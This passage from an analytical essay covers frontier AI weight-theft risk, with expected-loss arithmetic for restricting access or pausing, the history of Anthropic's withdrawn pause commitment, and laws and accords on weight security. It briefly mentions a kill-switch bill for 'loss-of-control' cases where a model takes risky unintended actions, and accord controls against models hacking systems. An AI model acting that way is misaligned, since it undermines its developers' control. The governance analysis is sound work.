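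Lives are a more natural unit for harm in biology. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a study by the same institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert thought the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a test of solving problems in virology. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. H for any one stolen model would include only part of that, because other models would contribute to the risk too.

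### Allowing for competitors

A theft does less additional harm if a rival with weaker security would have created the same danger anyway. If the probability of that is q, the developer should multiply the harm it avoids by 1 − q. At q = 0.5, the break-even cost of restriction halves to about 0.0019H a week, or $9.3 million when H is $5 billion. The figures for a pause also halve. A developer can easily set q too high, because a rival's poorly guarded model creates the same danger in full only once its weights have been stolen or released.

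The value of q should also rise with the length of the wait. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported David Sacks's June estimate that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China. The same article described a new Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, as able to match the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On Sacks's estimate, a developer that needs 26 weeks to upgrade might finish before an equally capable Chinese model appeared, but one that needs two years almost certainly would not.

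### Two years of exposure

Half a year is a short time to build protection against states. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, reports a poll taken at an AI security workshop in November 2024. In the poll, 56% of participants disagreed that a whole frontier development effort could reach SL5 in less than six months, even if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion. Dean forecast that it would take about 12 months, starting from SL3 and with a top-priority government effort. At λ = 0.5%, the chance of theft over 12 months is 22.9%.

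Over 104 weeks, which is closer to the timetable of the draft SL5 standard, the risk reaches about 40.5%. Restricting access reduces it to about 9.9%, so two years with strict controls carry nearly as much risk as six months without them. Training the successor under ordinary access has an expected loss of 1.22H, and pausing would avoid 0.81H of that.

The break-even cost of restriction is about 0.0029H a week, lower than in the 26-week case, because over a long enough period someone is likely to steal even a restricted model. The weekly cost of a pause probably rises, because a long pause does a developer more lasting damage than a short one.

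Competitors matter more over this period. Suppose the developer has a nine-month lead, so that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in week 39, and thefts after that date do no additional harm. Restriction then avoids a loss of 0.139H instead of 0.307H, as if q were about 0.55. With a six-month lead, the equivalent q is about 0.69. But the developer could lift the restriction once the rival's model was out, and over the 39 weeks the restriction would have avoided a loss of about 0.0036H a week, almost as much as in the 26-week case. The prospect of being overtaken is therefore a good reason to plan an end to the restriction, but not to forgo it.

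### Published estimates of theft

No developer appears to have published a probability that someone will steal its weights. Anthropic has published an estimate for jailbreaks, and expected highly effective, publicly known universal ones to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In its February risk report, it said only that stealing the weights would be "very challenging" for most attackers, which does not cover the most capable ones.

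Dean defines each security level as a 95% chance of holding off the matching class of attacker for two months. If such attackers were always trying, this would imply a weekly hazard of about 0.6%, close to the invented figure. But the 95% comes from a definition rather than a measurement, and a company at SL3 that faced a determined state would be less likely to hold it off.

In the November 2024 poll, 21 of the 27 people who answered agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. That 78% is the share who agreed, not the probability of a theft. If "most likely" means a chance of at least 50%, their answer implies a hazard of at least 0.26% a week for all American companies combined. People who attend AI security workshops are also probably more worried than most.

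In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of proprietary weights before 2027 at 41%. Few people had traded, and two automated traders posted lower estimates in the comments, of about 18% and 25%. The question covers only cyberattacks that a company discloses, so a theft of any kind should be more likely than a "yes".

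The table converts these figures into a hazard for one company. It divides the poll and market figures equally among four companies, which is crude, and again assumes that restriction removes four fifths of the hazard.

| Basis | Weekly hazard | Chance of theft in 26 weeks | Break-even weekly cost of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop poll, reading "most likely" as 50% | 0.065% | 2% | 0.0005H |
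| Manifold, lower estimate by an automated trader | 0.17% | 4% | 0.0013H |
| Manifold, market price | 0.44% | 11% | 0.0033H |
| Invented figure | 0.5% | 12% | 0.0037H |
| Dean's definition of a security level | 0.6% | 14% | 0.0043H |

The answers differ by a factor of about eight, and the true figure could lie outside that range. The uncertainty about H is even larger, so a developer that wanted a better calculation should probably start by refining its estimate of the harm.

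A sounder way to estimate λ is to multiply the number of serious attempts each week by the chance that one succeeds. One attempt every ten weeks with a 5% chance of success gives 0.5% a week. RAND's experts scored how likely a single operation was to carry out each kind of attack, but those scores can't be used directly as the chance of success. The experts generally assumed an average technology company with SL1 security, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to getting the weights, even if he never got them.

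### What the calculation leaves out

The weekly hazard probably won't stay constant. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's reasons for expecting theft to become harder to prevent. New computing sites come online with uneven security, and attackers improve faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other routes to its models' abilities, such as training a copy on their answers. If λ rose steadily from 0.5% to 1% over 26 weeks, the chance of theft would be 17.7%, compared with 12.2% at a constant 0.5%. If it kept climbing at the same rate for two years, the chance would be 79%. A rising hazard favours acting early and makes a long wait much more dangerous than the constant rate implies.

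λ is hard to estimate from experience because some thefts go undetected. Suppose four companies each faced a weekly hazard of 0.5% for two years. The chance of no theft would be only 12.5%. But if only one theft in ten became public, the chance of seeing none would be 81%, and the lack of any confirmed case up to December 2025 would be very weak evidence against a hazard that high.

Low detection rates are plausible. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them, and expert panels convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that many AI companies were vulnerable to "undetected compromise". In a January 2025 poll that Dean cites, ten participants gave the American government a 46.9% chance of discovering within a month that a state had stolen frontier weights in 2027. Doubt can persist even after a thorough investigation. In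 September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, still gave a 7% chance that the models in the Hugging Face incident would be confirmed before 2027 to have taken OpenAI weights.

The formula also leaves out the benefits of using the model. Defenders who lose access to it take longer to fix flaws, and the developer should count the resulting harm against restriction. For a model as useful to defenders as Mythos Preview, this could reverse the result.

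Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimates that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. A developer that thinks a theft could contribute even slightly to such an event will get an H so large that almost any precaution seems worthwhile. A developer that leaves such events out may get an H thousands of times smaller. The formula can't show which developer is right, but both would rank the options the same way by expected loss.

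## Whether a promise to pause can be believed

A developer can work out which response would lead to the smallest loss and still not choose it when the time comes. Competitors, governments and the company's own staff have to judge in advance whether it would pause. Anthropic promised for more than two years that it would, then withdrew the promise, so its record is the best available test of whether such a promise can be believed.

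### What a credible promise needs

People who argue about Anthropic's policy often ask whether it tied the company "to the mast". In Homer's story, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs. The plan works because he can't untie the ropes himself.

A promise to pause has the same difficulty, because it is much easier to make than to keep. For outsiders to believe it, the conditions have to be clear enough that the company can't argue its way out of them, and someone outside the company has to be able to detect a breach. Breaking the promise also has to hurt the company, and the company must not be free to rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. A weakness in one of these can undo the rest. A heavy penalty is useless if nobody can detect the breach, and so is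 a clear condition that the company can replace the week before it applies.

A promise can meet all these tests and still be unwise. Odysseus knew what the danger was and roughly how long it would last, but an AI company writing its policy in 2023 had to guess at both.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. The tests were meant to give warning with a sixfold margin of effective compute before the real danger. If a model reached the warning level and the next level of security wasn't ready, training would stop until it was, unless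 Anthropic decided that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's rules allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to prevent. Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could. Ordinary competition did not qualify. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk.

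In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover competitors. If another leading developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements on the grounds that it would be adding little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in urging the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this escape clause, which Anthropic put in a footnote, made all of its commitments conditional in principle.

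METR had suggested a similar clause in 2023, when it introduced this type of policy. Under METR's version, a developer would first have to exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying, and then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In its first policy, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3. In March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3, it dropped the general rule behind that promise as unnecessarily complex. It added two thresholds that would call for stronger protections, which served part of the original purpose, but it never specified the ASL-4 protections. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard by excluding more insiders from the attackers the standard covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version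 2.2* (2025), published that month, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The commitment ended on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made security at about SL4 an industry-wide recommendation that the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and added two narrow promises to delay, both of which depend on what competitors do. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to maintain the protections it still promises unconditionally.

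Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the two promises don't cover. This is some indication of the company's intentions, but it would be very hard to show that the company hadn't strongly considered a pause.

### How the promise measured up

The table compares the three periods. The last column draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

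| | September 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear conditions | Scheduled tests with a numerical margin, but no definition of ASL-4 | Thresholds, with more left to the company's judgement | A delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Outsiders able to see a breach | Test results, where Anthropic thought it could share them | Overviews of its reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
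| Cost of breaking it | Damage to reputation | The same, but less if the escape clause applied | The same, but with much less to break |
| Limits on rewriting it | Board approval after consulting the Trust | The same | The same |

Anthropic's conditions have become vaguer, though the early ones, which included numbers, were less precise than they looked. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has said that the first versions contained "ambiguities you could drive a truck through", and that none of them made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend.

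The current conditions have a similar problem. The promises to delay cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic redefined that threshold in April and again in July. To its credit, it still declared in November that it had met the threshold. But as Zinner reported, that finding rested on forecasts, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has a "highly capable" model and must therefore submit its next Risk Report for outside review.

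Outsiders can see more than they could in 2023. Anthropic has to commission a third party about once a year to check that it followed its own procedures, and the Trust can now demand an external review. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its internal risk teams. The evaluators would check the company's safety practices and report incidents.

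These arrangements were not designed mainly to catch weak protection of the weights. The policy calls for reviewers with experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but not for anyone who knows how to break into a data centre. Access to unredacted Risk Reports inside the company has also narrowed. Until July, Anthropic had to share them with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Now it has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic gave the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth as reasons. These are sensible reasons for a company worried about spies, but fewer people can now notice that something is wrong.

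The power to rewrite the policy has hardly changed. The board still has the final say, and its voting members include people the policy is meant to bind. The Trust has no veto under the policy. The company must publish each revision, which prevents it from breaking a promise secretly but not from withdrawing it.

### The case for withdrawing it

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily believe Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that the company is responsible for giving that impression. But he says a voluntary pause was not a core goal when he and METR developed the idea of such policies in 2023. They wanted to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks a policy can do all this without a binding promise.

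Karnofsky's main objection is that a rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later only if the company correctly predicts what will be needed. If it predicts badly, the promise gets in the way of doing the right thing. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, or come to resent safety work in general. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He says he favors that balance because he expects it to reduce risk more in the end, not because he values business goals for themselves.

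He would replace the promise with public goals that are ambitious but achievable. He writes that a runner in a five-kilometre race will finish faster by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for the world record. Missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. He admits this is a weaker threat than having to stop training, but he thinks the goals make up for it by being specific and realistic.

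The early results are mixed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks that get past its biological weapons filters and comparing it with what outsiders had found through its reward programmes between April and September. But it postponed the first phase of its project on isolated research, which would help protect the weights, by more than four months. Two goals are too few to judge the method by, but they are consistent with the worry that achievable goals will favour problems a company already knows how to solve over those it doesn't, such as protecting weights from states.

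Karnofsky also defends revising the policy in advance, on principle. Anthropic could instead have kept its promise until it was about to apply, then used the escape clause. He thinks this would have taught other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, without alarming anyone.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as the higher thresholds approached, when it could see what keeping the promise would require. This was more honest than waiting, but it also meant that nobody ever saw the promise tested. An outsider would have observed much the same thing whether Anthropic had learned from experience or simply did not want to make the sacrifice.

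Karnofsky answers the complaint that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time by saying that he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and that it took a long and difficult effort. That effort is evidence that the policy had some influence inside the company. But a year of persuading colleagues is a small obstacle compared with a pause that might last several years, and the people he had to persuade worked for the company or sat on its board, apart from the Trust, which the company had to consult.

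### The charge that Anthropic broke its word

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Some said they were aiming to withstand hackers working for states and were ready to pause if they couldn't. Habryka thought that level of security was unachievable and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. By his account, nearly every employee he spoke to dismissed this, and many told him he did not know enough about security to judge.

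He was right about the outcome, but the employees may have believed what they said. Habryka argues that their sincerity hardly matters, because some of them helped write the policy and the company benefited from the impression they gave.

His best-documented example is an online exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Someone complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would actually pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. He has since said that he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they would never change. That is a fair account of his words if they are read narrowly, but someone who asks when a company would actually stop is asking about more than the current wording, and Hubinger gave no hint that the wording might change.

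Anthropic gave the same impression in more formal settings. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, it said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. This is stronger evidence than remembered conversations, because Anthropic wrote it for a government that was deciding how to handle the technology.

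The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He agrees with Karnofsky that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise, and he does not think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that people relied on the promise and that breaking it will make later agreements harder. He also rejects Karnofsky's objection to people treating the policy as sacred. He argues that the anger that follows a broken promise was the only thing enforcing this one, so a company that objects to the anger is objecting to having made a promise at all.

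How much people relied on the promise is harder to establish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge University, said the commitments had helped Anthropic to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas conceded that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought it mattered less than earlier talk that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI. He also said that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement by presenting the commitments as firmer than they were. He disagreed that the promise had weakened regulation, because its aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. Karnofsky has said he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom and which plans depended on it.

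Thomas also said that many staff could see discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025. Anthropic published two revisions after that date, and the second still called the policy a public commitment. The discussions were not yet a decision, and the board apparently approved the change only shortly before its release. But anyone who joined Anthropic in the summer of 2025 because of the pause commitment would have wanted to know that a colleague hired to work on the policy was trying to remove that commitment.

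The critics have the stronger argument about the first version. Anthropic ruled out competition as an excuse in 2023, so it is hard to argue that the promise always depended on what others did. From October 2024 the text supports Anthropic more, because the company disclosed in the footnote that it might lower its requirements if a competitor did not match them.

A promise to pause is still worth something even if the company can revise it. The policy pushed Anthropic to build the ASL-3 protections, although the company trimmed the security requirement days before having to meet it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, says that AI companies renege on expensive safety promises whenever they come due. But the record suggests that a revisable promise can get a company to do difficult things, as long as they don't threaten its competitive position.

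One reader of Mowshowitz's post was distressed that people criticised Anthropic more harshly for breaking safety promises than they criticised OpenAI, which the reader thought had laughed at the idea of safety. If a company suffers more for breaking a strict promise than for never making one, other companies will learn to promise less.

### Why two outside researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, mainly because without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought less had been lost than other critics did.

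They compared three courses open to the company. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own reasoning would have left it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in exchange. They preferred the third, and thought the list of safety goals and the Risk Reports were worth having, especially since the reports cover some models that only employees use.

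Their comparison would be persuasive if those were the only choices, but Anthropic could also have kept a promise to pause for a shorter time, such as up to three months, while it looked for a better solution. Williams and Freund themselves suggest other easy additions, including a minimum level of staff or spending for the safety goals and a rule that the board must approve releasing any model above a certain capability.

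They remained worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also thought that a company that blamed a lack of collective action should press harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for dangers including cyberattacks and automated AI research. In September, he called for a slower pace. These appeals don't restore the promise, but they make it more plausible that Anthropic dropped it because it thought pausing alone was futile, not because it had stopped caring about the danger.

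### Pauses that nobody had promised

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of this sort of policy. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their training for weeks at a time.

These pauses are evidence that some companies will give up time for safety, but they don't quite contradict Karnofsky. OpenAI was reacting to incidents and chose what to stop and when to restart, and its written halt rule seems to have had little influence on those decisions. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining came nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause. It does not appear to have announced any pause under the promise during the 29 months it was in force.

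Mowshowitz came closer to predicting this. He had more hope that a company would take a stand in the present than that it would keep a promise to take one later. A company that stops after an incident can explain its reasons to staff and investors who have also read about the incident, while one that stops because of a promise it wrote three years earlier has to defend the promise too. Mowshowitz also said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks probably doesn't meet that test, though it is more than many of Anthropic's critics expected in the spring.

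A simple calculation helps explain why companies will pause for weeks but are unlikely to keep a promise to pause for years. Suppose a pause costs a company *c* a week, and breaking its promise would cost it *P* in lost trust. A company that considered only its own interests would keep the promise for up to *P*/*c* weeks. If *c* were $200 million and *P* were $4 billion, that would be 20 weeks. Reaching SL5 might take roughly two and a half years. A pause that long would cost $26 billion, so *P* would have to be 6.5 times as large for the company to keep its promise.

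The numbers are invented, and a company that cares about the danger will hold out for longer than this. But the calculation is too generous in another respect, because it treats the weekly cost of pausing and the penalty for breaking the promise as fixed. The weekly cost probably rises as competitors pull ahead and researchers leave. The penalty may shrink, since people more readily forgive a company for breaking a promise that now seems unreasonable. Karnofsky expects general audiences to see a long unilateral pause as unreasonable once they understand what it involves.

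A company that intended to pause for years would have to prepare by setting aside cash to pay its staff, arranging computing contracts it could postpone, and making sure its investors accepted the possibility. Anthropic's 2023 promise to plan its finances for a pause was therefore one of the most useful parts of its original policy, because it would have made the main promise easier to keep. Version 3.4 no longer includes it among the governance commitments. The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses of 2026 were too short to need such preparation, so they are little evidence of whether either company could survive a long one.

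### Whether other developers followed

Williams and Freund feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use its change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. Karnofsky hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's new framework, and saw little harm in their admitting that they wouldn't pause alone.

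There is little evidence so far. METR's comparison of developers' frameworks dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic's change, so it can't show whether G42, Microsoft, Meta or Magic have kept their pause clauses since.

OpenAI's framework kept its halt rule for Critical models through the autumn of 2026. It also kept an escape clause, which OpenAI had added in April 2025, six months after Anthropic added one. OpenAI has strengthened its practice with new safety reviews, but it is still rewriting the framework, so the halt rule could be strengthened or removed.

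The tracked capability levels in Google DeepMind's April revision, which came two months after Anthropic's, should give the company earlier warning that a model is becoming dangerous. That would make a pause easier to plan, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

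## Laws, audits and agreements that could make a pause binding

A developer can rewrite or withdraw a promise that nobody else enforces, but laws and outside auditors could limit that freedom. By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force that covered the security of model weights, New York's was due to take effect within weeks, and six companies had signed an accord with President Donald Trump. None of these clearly lets a government stop a training run on the grounds that the weights are badly protected, though the European rules come closest.

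### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in Europe to protect those models, and the infrastructure that holds them, adequately against attack. A Code of Practice gives the details in its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

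Each company that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code doesn't list state attackers, but a company that hires former intelligence officers to counter foreign spies would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them.

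An appendix to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, lists fairly specific measures for reaching the goal. A company must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies, and check the background of anyone who might get access. Such a register might have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when its first sweep for a dangerous research model missed a checkpoint. Companies can phase in the measures as their models become more capable, or substitute others that achieve the same purpose.

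The security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, but the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A model that is worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at programming might still be more dangerous in biology. The company has to protect the weights of any other model until it publishes or securely deletes them, so the rules still cover an encrypted checkpoint in a vault.

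The Code also has what is, on its face, a pause rule that covers training. A company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks, including theft, are acceptable. If they aren't, or it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must fix the problem before proceeding. It can restrict or withdraw the model, add protections, and assess the risks again.

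However, the company decides what counts as acceptable. Its criteria must leave a safety margin for tests that understate a model's abilities and for protections that fail, and it must justify them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. A developer that rates its risk as low while its security is at SL3, as Anthropic has done, could still use the same reasoning in Europe unless officials rejected it.

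A company can also rewrite its framework. It must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version, so officials may learn of a change only after the company has adopted it. But the AI Act applies whatever the framework says. A company that amended its framework to excuse poor security could break the law even if it followed the new version exactly.

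The European Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers work mainly through the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on sale. The Code's rule against proceeding with development therefore goes further than the Commission's clearest powers, which may not cover an unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2. Even the developer of a commercial model only has to send the AI Office its main safety report by launch, when a thief may already have had months to take the weights.

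That report could still be very useful. It must describe the Security Goal, the protections in place and how far they align with guidance such as RAND's study, and explain why the company decided to proceed. The AI Office could learn from it which class of attacker a company is prepared for, which outsiders have so far had to guess. The office needs enough experts to judge what the company reports. When the Code appeared, the chairs who led the drafting of this chapter wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

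### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for these protections, so a company that described SL2 protections and maintained them would satisfy this part of the law.

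SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its current framework, but the company can rewrite the framework first without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

A company can keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the state enforces. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI similarly has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

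The law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it counts a theft of weights as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency quietly copied a model, the developer might not have to report it under that provision until somebody was hurt. The EU Code is stricter and calls for a first report within five days of a serious breach, including the theft of weights.

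California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not give the state the power to stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, companies write their own frameworks and can revise them.

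### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

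The Accord's stated scope does not appear to include weight security. As quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the controls are supposed to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. "Cybersecurity" here most naturally refers to a type of danger from the model. The internal team and outside auditor only have to check that these controls work, so an auditor could complete the job without checking whether a spy could copy the weights.

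The companies could still include theft when they write their standards. Under the timetable in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

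The Accord creates no new legal requirements and has no stated penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it in many ways as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. For weight theft, one of those questions is what happens at companies that didn't sign. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host Anthropic's models, are not among the six signatories.

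### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the American government more direct power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be in a stronger position to try again, because he is about to join the leadership of a Democratic House.

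The bill would require companies to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill was a response to the Hugging Face incident, and it is poorly suited to weight theft. The department could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Theft by humans doesn't meet that description, and shutting down the developer's copy would not affect the thief's. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, that a company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. An unreleased model would be exempt,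 and so might a new one with no sales history.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it, which began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The government already has some power over access, since it ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from two models. Neither that order nor the bill gives the government a clear way to halt the training of a successor model.

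A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to keep state laws that give more protection than the federal rules, but had not yet published the text of her proposal.

| Instrument | What it requires on weight security | Can it stop training? | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
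|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Adequate protection against attackers the company specifies | The Code says not to proceed if risk is unacceptable, but official powers focus on the market | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow the company's own practices | No | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
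| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | No | State office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Nothing explicit | No | Auditor hired by the company | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Nothing explicit | Probably not | Department of Homeland Security | $20 million a day |

Most of these penalties are small compared with the cost of a pause. If stopping cost a company $200 million a week, as in the earlier example, California's maximum penalty for one violation would equal the cost of about 50 minutes of the pause. Defying an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act would cost $140 million a week, which is less than obeying it would cost if the order were as expensive as a pause. A European fine of 3% on a company with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion, the cost of pausing for seven and a half weeks. A recall could cost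 far more, because the company would lose its European sales of the model. Companies also face pressure beyond fines, since few executives would want to tell investors that they were openly defying the government.

### Auditing the security of weights

An auditor would have to look beyond a company's policies to tell whether its weights are safe. The first step would be to compare the register of copies with storage records and cloud partners' accounts, to find any copies the register omits. The auditor would also have to check who can approve access, who holds the encryption keys, and who can raise the limit on outgoing data.

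The best evidence would come from trying to steal the weights. Testers could start from outside the company, from an ordinary employee's account, and from inside a cloud partner's data centre. The target should be a dummy file of the same size, stored and protected in the same way, so that a successful test doesn't create another copy of a dangerous model.

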